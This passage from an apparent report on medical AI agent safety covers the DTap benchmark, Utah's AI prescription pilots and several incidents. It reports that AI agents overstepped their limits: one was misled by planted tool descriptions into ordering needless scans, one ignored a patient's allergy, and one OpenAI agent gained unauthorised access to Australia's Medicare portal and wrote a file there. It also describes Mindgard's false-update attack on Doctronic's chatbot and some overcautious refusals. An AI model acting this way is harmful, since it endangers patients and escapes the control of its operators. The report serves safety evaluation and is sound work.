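In all the tests above, the models produced text. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that could use tools in simulated workplaces, including a medical service. Several of the researchers work at Virtue AI, which sells security for AI systems. The medical agents diagnosed patients, planned treatment and prepared bills. An attack counted as successful only if the harmful result, such as an order for an unnecessary scan, appeared in the simulation, so the test did not rely on a language model's opinion.

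This way of scoring also catches successful attacks that a test of the final message alone would record as failed. Across the platform, agents built with OpenAI's and Google's frameworks often carried out a harmful tool call and then refused the request.

In the direct attacks, the user was the attacker and could sometimes also tamper with tools or data. In the indirect attacks, an honest user gave the agent an ordinary task, and the attacker planted text in the tools' descriptions or the data. The table gives results for eight of the ten agents. Each agent combines a model with a framework, the software that runs the agent's tools.

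| Model and framework | Ordinary medical tasks completed | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, OpenAI Agents SDK | 66% | 71% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | 86% | 60% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2, OpenClaw | 68% | 43% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5, OpenClaw | 91% | 30% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenClaw | 91% | 81% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 66% | 75% | 52% |
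| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 58% | 55% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Google ADK | 82% | 63% | 49% |

These rates are higher than they would be for a random set of attacks, because the researchers kept attacks that had worked against a stand-in agent, such as one running GPT-5.1. An automated attacker had up to ten attempts to improve each attack against the stand-in, and the researchers then replayed the same attacks on every agent. An attacker who tailored each attempt to the agent under test might do better than these replayed attacks.

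Chen and colleagues conclude that newer models have become more useful for clinical work while their security has stayed largely the same. They base this on the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's framework, where the share of ordinary tasks completed rose by 20 percentage points and attack success fell by about 10. Security did improve somewhat, but a malicious user still succeeded in six out of ten attempts.

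The other results fit this conclusion less well. In OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 completed far more tasks than GPT-5.2, and indirect attacks on it succeeded less than half as often. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed as many tasks as GPT-5.5, but indirect attacks on it succeeded more than three times as often. An agent's clinical usefulness is therefore a poor guide to its security. The framework also matters. Moving GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's framework to OpenClaw cut the success rate of direct attacks from 71% to 43% but barely changed the rate for indirect attacks.

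#### Allergies, costs and privacy

The averages combine kinds of harm with very different success rates. Agents were especially weak at refusing to prescribe a drug to which the patient was allergic. When a user told them to prescribe it, without any attack technique, they complied in 23% to 67% of cases, depending on the agent. With attack techniques, the range rose to 47% to 87%. Chen and colleagues suggest that models treat an instruction to ignore an allergy as plausible clinical judgement. Doctors do sometimes override a recorded allergy because the record is wrong, but an agent that accepts the instruction without checking the reason could cause a fatal reaction.

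A buyer should look beyond the average success rate of attacks. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall success rate for indirect attacks, 17%, but they made it ignore an allergy 60% of the time. GPT-5.4 ignored an allergy 10% of the time, although its overall rate was 38%.

Attacks that raised costs also worked well, provided that each step looked reasonable by itself. Indirect attacks led GPT-5.4 to order an unnecessary expensive test in 85% of cases and to choose a needlessly expensive drug in 86%, but never to order an obviously excessive number of tests. In one case, a false hospital policy in a tool's description led it to order a colonoscopy and a pelvic MRI for a patient with straightforward haemorrhoids. Both procedures would cost money and expose the patient to some risk, yet a reviewer who looked at either order alone might see nothing wrong.

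Privacy violations were usually harder to induce. None of the eight agents with detailed results released unneeded patient identifiers when a user plainly told them to. Direct attacks that used attack techniques succeeded between 0% and 23% of the time against seven of the agents, but 93% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Indirect attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 57% of the time. Each rate comes from about 30 attacks, so an agent with a measured rate of 0% could have a true rate of up to about 12%. The test measured only whether an attacker could cause a violation, but an agent may also open identifiers it does not need when nobody is attacking it.

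### The studies side by side

| Study | What the attacker could change | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, main test | The patient's message on its way to the model | Unsafe treatment recommended at turn 4 | 83–100% by model |
| The same study, flagship models | The patient's first message on its way to the model | Thalidomide recommended in pregnancy | 4 or 5 runs out of 5 |
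| Lee and colleagues, MPIB, direct | The user's question | Severe harm, according to an AI judge | 64–99% |
| MPIB, indirect | A retrieved document | Severe harm, according to an AI judge | 2–64% |
| Zhou and colleagues | One sentence beside an exam question | A correct answer became wrong | 51.5% on average |
| Linzmayer and Elhadad, GPT-5.4 | One sentence beside an exam question | The model chose the false option | 21% with invented evidence, 49% with a bare assertion |
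| Sakib and colleagues | One passage in the patient's record | A correct answer became the attacker's choice | 22–61% |
| Chen and colleagues, medical, direct | The user's request, sometimes also tools and data | The harmful result appeared in the simulation | 30–81% |
| The same study, medical, indirect | Tool descriptions and data | The harmful result appeared in the simulation | 17–66% |

The rates in the last column can't be used to rank the models by safety, because the studies differ in nearly everything else in the table too. In studies that tried both routes, malicious text in the user's message usually worked better than text planted elsewhere. This was true for every model in the main MPIB comparison and for eight of the ten medical agents that Chen and colleagues tested. The two routes used different questions or goals, so the route may not explain the whole difference, but the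 pattern fits the way developers train models to follow their users.

The lower rates may still matter more to a clinic, because planted text can reach many patients whose requests are honest.

### Results on newer models

No medical results appear to have been published yet for the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released since mid-2026. GPT-5.5 is the newest commercial model in these studies, and its results depend heavily on the test. In the July check by the MPIB team, 63% of its answers to malicious questions counted as severely harmful, about the same as for much older models. None of its 64 answers to poisoned documents counted as severely harmful, which puts the true rate for that test below about 6%. The medical agents built on GPT-5.5 were among the more secure in the simulated workplace.

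Developers may have improved resistance further since then. But a fixed set of attacks written for last year's models may understate what a determined attacker could do to this year's, so a low success rate on an old benchmark would be weak evidence that a new model is secure.

The most recent evidence concerns models that anyone can download. In October 2026, Sakib and colleagues reported testing one of these, Qwen3.8-27B, on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Without other agents to discuss the case, the model answered 91% correctly when it was not under attack. A single added passage changed 29% of those correct answers to the ones the attacker wanted.

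## What did the Utah prescription pilots show?

Utah was the first US state to let an AI agent help renew prescriptions for real patients. The company Doctronic began the first pilot in January 2026, and within weeks security researchers had misled its public chatbot into giving dangerous advice. Doctronic and the state replied that the agent in the pilot could not have acted on that advice. This addresses the most alarming findings, but published data do not yet show how the agent would handle a patient who tried to mislead it.

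### What the state allowed

The Utah legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, partly to test AI products that existing rules would block. The Office can waive a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with possible extensions, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The Office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains Doctronic's terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. Utah cannot waive federal law, but according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

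The state's Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice against these renewals. It also agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI had authorised, provided the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page describes the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the Division's agreement not to discipline named prescribers.

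The agent may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it and the drug is on a fixed list. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance (a drug restricted by law because people may misuse it). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the list has 191 drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control, and that the company left out all injectable drugs. The list includes blood thinners, for which a wrong or missed renewal can be dangerous.

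The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, excludes "controlled or addictive substances". But the signed list included a headache remedy containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence. The Office has since removed butalbital and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. Its FAQ doesn't explain either change.

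### From request to pharmacy

A patient proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the photograph and checks that the names match. It then searches Surescripts, a US network that carries prescription records, and sends the case to a physician if a newer prescription has a different dose or schedule.

The agent then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and any tests the drug requires, and compares the answers with clinical guidelines. If the renewal seems appropriate, the system sends it to the pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. It hands complicated or contradictory cases to a physician, and the patient or pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

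Lisinopril, the drug in the earlier refill example, is on the list. The agreement does not require access to the patient's full health record. The Surescripts query might reveal the new spironolactone prescription, but the agent would depend on the patient to say whether she had had a potassium test. In its May 2026 *Policy Memorandum*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to make access to the record a condition of the pilot. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, lists improved record requirements among the changes to the pilot but gives no details.

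The agreement has three phases of physician review. In the first, which was to cover 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, which covers the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision after the fact. In the third, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement requires Doctronic to report how often physicians agree with the AI but sets no minimum rate.

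The Office later extended the first phase. Each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions and the Office's approval before it can move to the next phase. The signed list sorts its drugs into at least nine classes, so if the groups match those classes, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance.

A group could still advance based almost entirely on renewals of its most common drugs. Flecainide was in the same group as lisinopril and the statins, which doctors prescribe far more often, so that group could have advanced with few or no flecainide renewals among its 250.

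### The test of the public chatbot

Mindgard, a British company that sells security testing for AI systems, tested Doctronic's public chatbot in January 2026. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* first reported the results in March. The testers used the chatbot as any member of the public could, and it accepted their false regulatory updates as genuine.

The chatbot then stated that the authorities had suspended Covid-19 vaccines, tripled the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin and classed methamphetamine as an unrestricted medicine. According to Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*, the chatbot also wrote the tripled dose into clinical notes, which went to a real doctor. These examples show that such an attack can work, but not how often it does.

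Mindgard told Axios that it contacted Doctronic's support team on 23 January and received an automated message two days later that the issue was resolved. Mindgard wrote again on 27 January to say that the flaws remained, and Doctronic closed the ticket a second time. Doctronic says it welcomes such reports and runs its own adversarial tests.

In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, replied that the Utah system was "structurally different" from the one Mindgard had tested. He said it reads the patient's medicines from their records, can renew only what a clinician has prescribed, checks doses against outside clinical databases and sends unusual cases to a physician. Doctronic excludes controlled drugs from all its programmes, and outside Utah a physician reviews every prescription before it is sent. Pavelle added that the unsafe text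 had appeared in a single session and had not changed how the system worked for anyone else. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, answered that his firm could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

The Office also concluded that the pilot's safeguards "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users", with hard stops against dispensing controlled drugs.

### What the reply leaves open

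If the limits work as Pavelle describes, they address the OxyContin and methamphetamine findings for the Utah pilot. A user might persuade the model to write that it will triple a dose, but the software that issues renewals would not make the change. The limits do not address the false vaccine advice, because they apply to prescriptions and not to what a public chatbot tells people about their health.

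The altered note is harder to dismiss because, in the first phase of the pilot and in Doctronic's services elsewhere, the last safeguard is a physician who relies on information the AI has gathered. Most doctors would notice a tripled opioid dose, but they would be less likely to notice a missing side effect or a blood test that never took place. A note can also outlast the session if it enters a patient's chart, so Pavelle's point about a single session does not fully apply.

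The limits also restrict which drugs and doses the agent can renew, but they don't establish whether the patient should still be taking the drug. Lisinopril can harm a fetus, yet renewing it for a patient who has become pregnant would pass every check on the drug and dose. Preventing that renewal depends on the agent's questions, the patient's answers and the model's judgement. Mindgard's test showed that a user could corrupt that kind of judgement in a related system.

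Patients usually have little to gain from such an attack. Pavelle doubted that there was "a large black market for statins", and a patient who wants to avoid a check-up can mislead a human doctor too. The black-market argument is weaker for butalbital, which was on the signed list. No outside test of the Utah version appears to be public, so the evidence that it would resist manipulation comes mainly from the company's description and the state's review.

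### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its Doctronic pilot. The AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases. The first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them and asked for more information about the rest, which then went to a second physician. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

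The AI did not recommend renewal in the other 28% of cases and, TechTarget reports, passed them to a physician. Physicians considered 31% of these decisions overly cautious. For 100 requests, these percentages give roughly the following counts.

| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 66 |
| Renew | First physician wanted more information, second approved | 4 |
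| Renew | Neither approved | 2 |
| Pass to a physician | Physician agreed with the decision | 19 |
| Pass to a physician | Physician called it overly cautious | 9 |

Excessive caution was therefore about four times as common as a recommendation that neither physician approved. Caution is the safer error, but a patient who runs out of a blood thinner while waiting for a doctor can also be harmed.

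The 97% figure needs care because a second physician saw only the cases that the first had not approved. The second review could raise the approval rate but never lower it. Suppose that second physicians had reviewed every recommendation and had also approved 91%. Six points of that 91% would be cases the first physician had not approved, so the share approved by both would be:

91% − 6% = 85%

The data are compatible with 97% approval by at least one physician and only 85% approval by both. The state's slides describe clinicians as agreeing with the AI about as often as with each other, but give no figures. If that is right, much of the disagreement with the AI may be ordinary variation between doctors.

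The physicians work for Doctronic, which wants the pilot to expand. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected, so they could easily miss a problem it had failed to ask about. The sample was small, and the published results don't indicate that anyone tried to deceive the system. High agreement under these conditions suggests that the AI usually handles honest, routine requests much as a company doctor would. It provides little evidence about rare serious errors and none about deliberate attacks.

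Doctronic's other co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might spare some patients a delay, but it could also let through more renewals that should wait. The agreement rates from the first five months would not apply to the adjusted system. In its FAQ, the Office tells companies to count handing over a case as correct behavior by the tool, and says the agreements give them no incentive to hand over fewer cases.

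Other official evidence is reassuring but limited. About three months into the pilot, the Office had received two monthly reports, and neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as posing no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had left most outcome measures to later phases.

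The state has also started an independent review, but no results appear to be public yet. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. Its initial term ended in October 2026, and the Office's FAQ that month still described any continuation as the Office's decision.

### The doctors' objections

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The Board said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects or stop a drug that no longer helps. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment could stay on poor treatment for months or years.

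The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the Division and the Office wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that a physician was still approving every renewal, and that the Board's role is advisory. This was a reasonable case against stopping the first phase, but it did not settle the Board's main objection, which applies most strongly once renewals go out without prior review. The Office and the Board have since set up a joint working group.

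Doctronic answers the objection by saying that doctors already renew many prescriptions without speaking to the patient. In its proposal, the company also notes that all but five Utah counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas. If the usual alternative is a hurried approval or no medicine at all, an agent that asks every patient about side effects could improve care. Testing that claim would require comparing the agent's patients with similar patients who renew in the usual way, and the published data include no such comparison.

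The evidence before launch was also indirect. Doctronic's proposal cited a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug for another 90 days. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a commentary in which the law professor Michelle Mello found meaningful safeguards in the pilot. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that Mello also pointed to the limited evidence before deployment and unresolved questions of accountability.

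In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and medical students, wrote to the Board about the published results. It argued that agreement rates alone do not show that the AI is safe to use independently, and urged the Board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence supports them. It wanted studies to check whether the system misses significant problems or wrongly refuses renewals, and whether it serves some groups of patients worse than others.

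The College also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. This is also a risk in the first phase, because the physicians see the AI's recommendation before they decide, and clinicians in the Kenyan study often let harmful advice through.

### Legion Health and Nolla Health

Utah has since approved other prescribing pilots with different terms. Legion Health's AI renews only maintenance psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants. According to a Utah Department of Commerce summary, it cannot renew controlled drugs, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

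Nolla Health's AI goes further because it can diagnose acne and recommend a new prescription. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported the approval on 5 October, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* confirms that patients are now using the service. The AI can choose only low-risk treatments applied to the skin. It must block or hand over anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

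| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew maintenance psychiatric drugs | Diagnose acne and start skin treatments |
| Physician review before the pharmacy | 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 250 requests | Every prescription in the first stage |
| Pass mark for the next stage | None in the signed agreement | Over 98% agreement | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |
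| Full review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Weekly reviews in the second stage |
| Long-term review | 5–10% of renewals each month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% of cases each month |

Legion's pass marks are strict, allowing at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000. At the 91% agreement Doctronic reported, 250 recommendations would produce 22 or 23 disagreements. The comparison is rough because Legion's narrower list may be easier to handle and the two companies may count agreement differently. Strict pass marks also give reviewers a reason to agree if they work for the company that has to meet them.

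The speed of a handover matters too, especially in psychiatry. TechRepublic reports that urgent reviews in the Legion pilot should reach a provider's queue within "24 business hours". If that means three eight-hour working days, the wait would be far too long for someone with suicidal thoughts who had no other way to get help.

Nolla's pass mark for agreement is lower than Legion's, but the ban on missed hard stops targets the errors most likely to cause harm. An agreement rate counts a missed pregnancy the same as a minor disagreement about a cream.

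Accounts of Nolla's first stage differ. The Office's FAQ requires two independent physicians to approve each prescription. Bruce describes approval by one physician for the first 100 patients, review after the fact up to the 500th, and review of a weekly sample after that. In both accounts, the AI cannot yet send a prescription to a pharmacy by itself.

The Nolla terms also provide for more outside scrutiny. The company must report a critical failure, data breach or severe harm to the state within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription in advance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets the company share de-identified patient data with state-vetted auditors. It also bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service.

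Some of the state's strictest conditions thus apply to acne creams, while the earlier agreement, which covers blood thinners and heart drugs, has no pass mark. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects to the staged design because human review becomes occasional as a pilot advances. None of the three companies appears to have published results from a stage in which its AI sent prescriptions to pharmacies without a physician's prior approval.

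## Which boundary violations matter most?

Nolla Health's terms in Utah allow some disagreement between the AI and its physicians, but no missed hard stops. Every clinic that uses an agent must similarly decide which boundary violations to guard against most, because it can't guard against all of them equally well. The worst is probably failing to pass an urgent case to a clinician, followed by changing orders or records without authority. Reading records unnecessarily usually does the least harm, although it can involve the most patients and is the hardest to notice.

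### Five kinds of overstep

An agent reads data without need when it opens a record, or part of one, that its task does not require. Privacy law can treat this as a breach even if the agent never shares the information. Disclosure means passing the information to someone with no right to it, such as another patient, a former colleague or a software company.

Changing records or orders without authority covers anything the agent books, cancels, edits or prescribes outside the steps the clinic allows.

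An agent can also advise beyond its clinical scope, for example by telling a patient to stop a drug when the clinic set it up only to book appointments. Failing to escalate is the same kind of violation, because an agent that carries on alone when its instructions require it to call a clinician is making a decision it has no authority to make.

Finally, an agent may act on a false claim of identity or approval. For example, a caller may pretend to be the patient's daughter, or a note may contain a false statement that a doctor has agreed. The simulated agents showed a similar weakness when they prescribed a drug despite a recorded allergy because a user told them to. A false claim does harm mainly by leading to one of the other oversteps, but it deserves separate treatment because the log may afterwards appear to contain a valid approval.

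### A ranking

| Rank and kind | Worst likely harm | Can anyone undo it? | Chance that someone notices | Patients affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advising beyond scope or failing to escalate | Death or lasting injury | Only if a clinician steps in early enough | Low, because a missing warning leaves little trace | One at a time, but the fault recurs with similar patients |
| 2. Changing records or orders | Death or lasting injury | Often, until someone acts on the order or copies the entry | Moderate, because pharmacists, nurses and patients may see the change | One at a time, or many if the agent works through a list |
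| 3. Acting on a false identity or approval | Depends on what the claim unlocks | Depends on what the agent then does | Low, because the approval looks valid | Usually one, but up to all the patients the account can reach |
| 4. Disclosing data | Distress or discrimination, and physical danger for a few | No, because deletion does not make people forget | High if a recipient reports it, low if the recipient wanted the data | From one to many thousands |
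| 5. Reading data without need | Usually none by itself | No, but little follows if the data stays inside the system | Very low | Up to all the patients the account can reach |

This ranking is a judgement that gives most weight to severity, then to reversibility, and uses the other two columns to separate kinds of violation that would otherwise rank closely. Missed escalation and unauthorised changes can both kill patients. A pharmacist usually still has to review an unauthorised prescription and may question it, but when an agent reassures a patient with chest pain, there may be nobody else in the conversation.

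The ranking also depends on the agent and the patient. Disclosure would rank higher for a tool that can search a whole hospital's records but can't place orders. For a patient hiding from a violent partner, disclosing their address could be as dangerous as giving them the wrong drug.

No published ranking of these five kinds of violation appears to exist. The nearest equivalent is the scoring in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI medical advice. It gives a mild error a weight of 1, a moderate error 8 and a severe error 24, whether the error is a harmful action or a harmful omission. Missed escalation and unauthorised changes of equal severity would therefore score the same. Disclosure and needless reading would not be scored, because the study's physicians rated only medical harm to the patient.

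Those weights would be a poor basis for comparing medical harm with privacy. If each patient's lost privacy counted as one mild error, a leak involving 25 people would outweigh an error that could kill someone. Wu and colleagues chose the weights because they kept the ranking of the tested models stable, not to show how much worse one harm is than another.

Unnecessary access to patient records is hard to prove even when a person does it. Mondaq's *IPC imposes second monetary penalty under Ontario's health privacy law* describes a $2,000 penalty in April 2026 after a clerk at a children's hospital inappropriately opened 436 patients' records. In another case, a clerk admitted to viewing records without authorisation, but the hospital told the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario that it could not find any such access in its audit results. Unnecessary access is harder to prove with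 an agent, because it opens many records in its ordinary work and may retrieve identifiers that never appear in its answer.

### The ranking applied to the refill request

The patient in the refill example takes lisinopril, and a heart clinic has just added spironolactone, so her potassium could rise to a dangerous level.

| Overstep | What it could look like | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to escalate | She writes that her legs are weak and her heart is fluttering, both possible signs of high potassium, and the assistant only tells her that the refill is in progress | A member of staff who happens to read her message in time |
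| Changing an order | The assistant doubles the lisinopril dose in the draft | The clinician who has to sign it |
| Accepting a false claim | A message from her account says that the heart clinic has checked her potassium, and the assistant records the result as normal | A clinician who looks for the result itself |
| Disclosing data | The assistant sends her name and date of birth to the interaction service, which needs only the names of her drugs | Software that removes identifiers before they leave the clinic |
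| Reading without need | The assistant opens notes from counselling she had years ago | Permissions that exclude those notes |

Requiring the clinician's signature protects the patient well against the doubled dose but poorly against the missed symptoms. The assistant causes the second harm without making any tool calls, so a check on those calls would not prevent it. The clinic needs a separate way to find urgent messages, such as a nurse who reads incoming messages or software that screens every message for warning signs before the assistant handles it.

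The ranks describe the worst plausible case of each kind of violation, and milder cases can fall in a different order. If the assistant added a potassium test to the patient's orders without authority, the test might well help her. Disclosing her date of birth would then be worse. The clinic should still prevent the unauthorised test, because the same access could let the assistant order something harmful next time.

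### An AI tool at hospital rounds

The Ontario meeting assistant mentioned earlier shows how a disclosure can happen without an attacker and how hard it is to reverse. *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario to the hospital, gives the details.

A physician who left the hospital in June 2023 had used his personal email address for a group of online meetings, contrary to hospital policy. The organiser did not remove him from the invitation, and it stayed in his personal calendar for more than a year. In September 2024, he installed Otter.ai, a general transcription tool, on his own device, and the tool had access to that calendar.

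On 23 September, Otter.ai joined the hospital's hepatology rounds, where doctors discuss patients with liver disease. The former physician did not attend. The tool recorded the meeting without notice, then emailed the 65 people on the invitation a summary and access to the transcript. The transcript covered seven inpatients and included their names, diagnoses and treatment.

In *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, law professor Teresa Scassa points out that the tool acted as the physician's agent, since it could find a meeting, attend it and share the results without his direct involvement. She warns that employees may not know all the functions or default settings of such tools. Nothing in the letter suggests that the physician meant to record the rounds.

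The hospital told everyone on the list to delete the email. Fifty-three of the 65 confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital also told the physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he did not respond to that request. The hospital wrote to the five surviving patients on 17 December, 85 days after the meeting, and reported the breach to the commissioner the same day.

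The hospital then blocked AI scribes on its own network, tightened its policy and added AI tools to its privacy training. The physician had completed the training in 2021 and 2022, before it covered AI. The network block would probably not have prevented this recording, because the tool belonged to someone who no longer worked there and joined through his personal calendar.

In October 2025, the commissioner's office recommended eight further steps:

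- ask Otter.ai directly to delete the patients' information;
- delete the email from the hospital accounts of the 12 people who had not confirmed, and follow up with any who had received it elsewhere;
- require the hospital's privacy office to contact outside companies itself after a breach like this;
- make it clearer that staff must use only hospital-approved devices for hospital work;
- audit how the hospital removes access when people leave, including access to calendar invitations;
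- use a virtual lobby for every online meeting that discusses patient information, so that the host has to admit each participant;
- check that the hospital's rules for AI scribes include continuing monitoring, human oversight and contractual safeguards;
- warn staff that privacy breaches can lead to monetary penalties.

The leaving procedure and the lobby address this incident most directly. Removing the physician from the invitation would have kept his tool out, and a lobby would have given the host a chance to refuse it. The hospital could have taken both steps without special AI software.

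The emails made the disclosure worse but also alerted the hospital to it. If Otter.ai had sent the summary only to its owner, the hospital might never have learned of the recording, and the tool could have joined later rounds. A hospital that counts only reported disclosures will therefore miss some of the most serious ones, where the recipient has a reason not to report them.

### The Medicare statistics portal

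The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal was researching medical spending for OpenAI and had no role in patient care. OpenAI was running it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The portal offers summary statistics to the public, but the agent also reached files behind the public pages.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare before it turned to the Medicare portal. The later dates in the table come mostly from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which summarises Australian and US news reports.

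| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June (early on 19 June in eastern Australia) | The agent entered the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident during a review of past training and test runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | Staff found the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
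| 15 September | The agency confirmed the flaw and told the Australian Signals Directorate |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learned of the incident |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident |
| 28 September | OpenAI published an apology |

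OpenAI said in an email that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a private account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or set up continuing access. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the government had also found no evidence of access to personal information but was still investigating.

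Albanese and OpenAI at first seemed to disagree about whether the agent had changed anything. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted that Albanese said the agent had written files to an internal server, while OpenAI's public account mentioned only summary statistics and internal file names. The email that ministers later released mostly resolves this, because it shows that OpenAI had already told the agency about the test file. The accounts still differ on scale, since Albanese referred to files and the email mentions one small file.

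Albanese called the event a hack, whereas OpenAI says in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". According to Bot Mutiny, the models reached four government systems in June.

The government most strongly criticised OpenAI's notification, which came 84 days after the access and about four weeks after OpenAI had recorded it. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared early findings sooner. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged both the timing and the method of notification inadequate. It also faulted the government's own procedures, which were built for malicious attacks and not designed to recognise and handle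 this kind of incident.

Hospitals can learn from the case even though no patient is known to have been harmed. The agent had no account on the portal, so restricting their own agents isn't enough to protect hospitals. Someone else's agent could enter through a flaw in a booking page or patient portal while doing an apparently harmless task. Hospitals therefore have to fix such flaws and watch for unusual access, as they would with a human intruder.

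OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the access, and Services Australia learned of it only from OpenAI. Coker quotes Ax Sharma of Manifold Security as warning that, without dedicated monitoring, organisations should assume they cannot see what their agents do. As a security company, Manifold has an interest in that advice, but the case supports it. A hospital also needs to agree with its vendors on how quickly they must report an incident and whom they must call, because an email to a general inbox can go unread over a weekend.

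The incident is poor evidence of how often a clinical agent would do the same, because this agent could research freely on the internet and lacked the usual safeguards. A refill assistant normally has a few fixed tools.

### Advice that leaves something out

A clinical agent is more likely to harm patients through incomplete advice than through a security breach. The NOHARM study by Wu and colleagues measured harmful advice given when no attacker was involved. Its cases came from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient. The researchers selected 100 cases, split evenly across ten specialties, and changed details to protect the patients' identities. They also made 1,000 variants that altered the description without changing the right advice.

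A panel of 29 board-certified physicians, 23 of them specialists or subspecialists, set the scoring standard. Three panel members independently rated each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or sending the patient to an emergency department. The study counted an error as potentially severe only if all three agreed that it was.

In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had suffered a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving the drug again, more slowly and with medicines to reduce the reaction. Wu and colleagues present GPT-5.5's answer as the stronger one.

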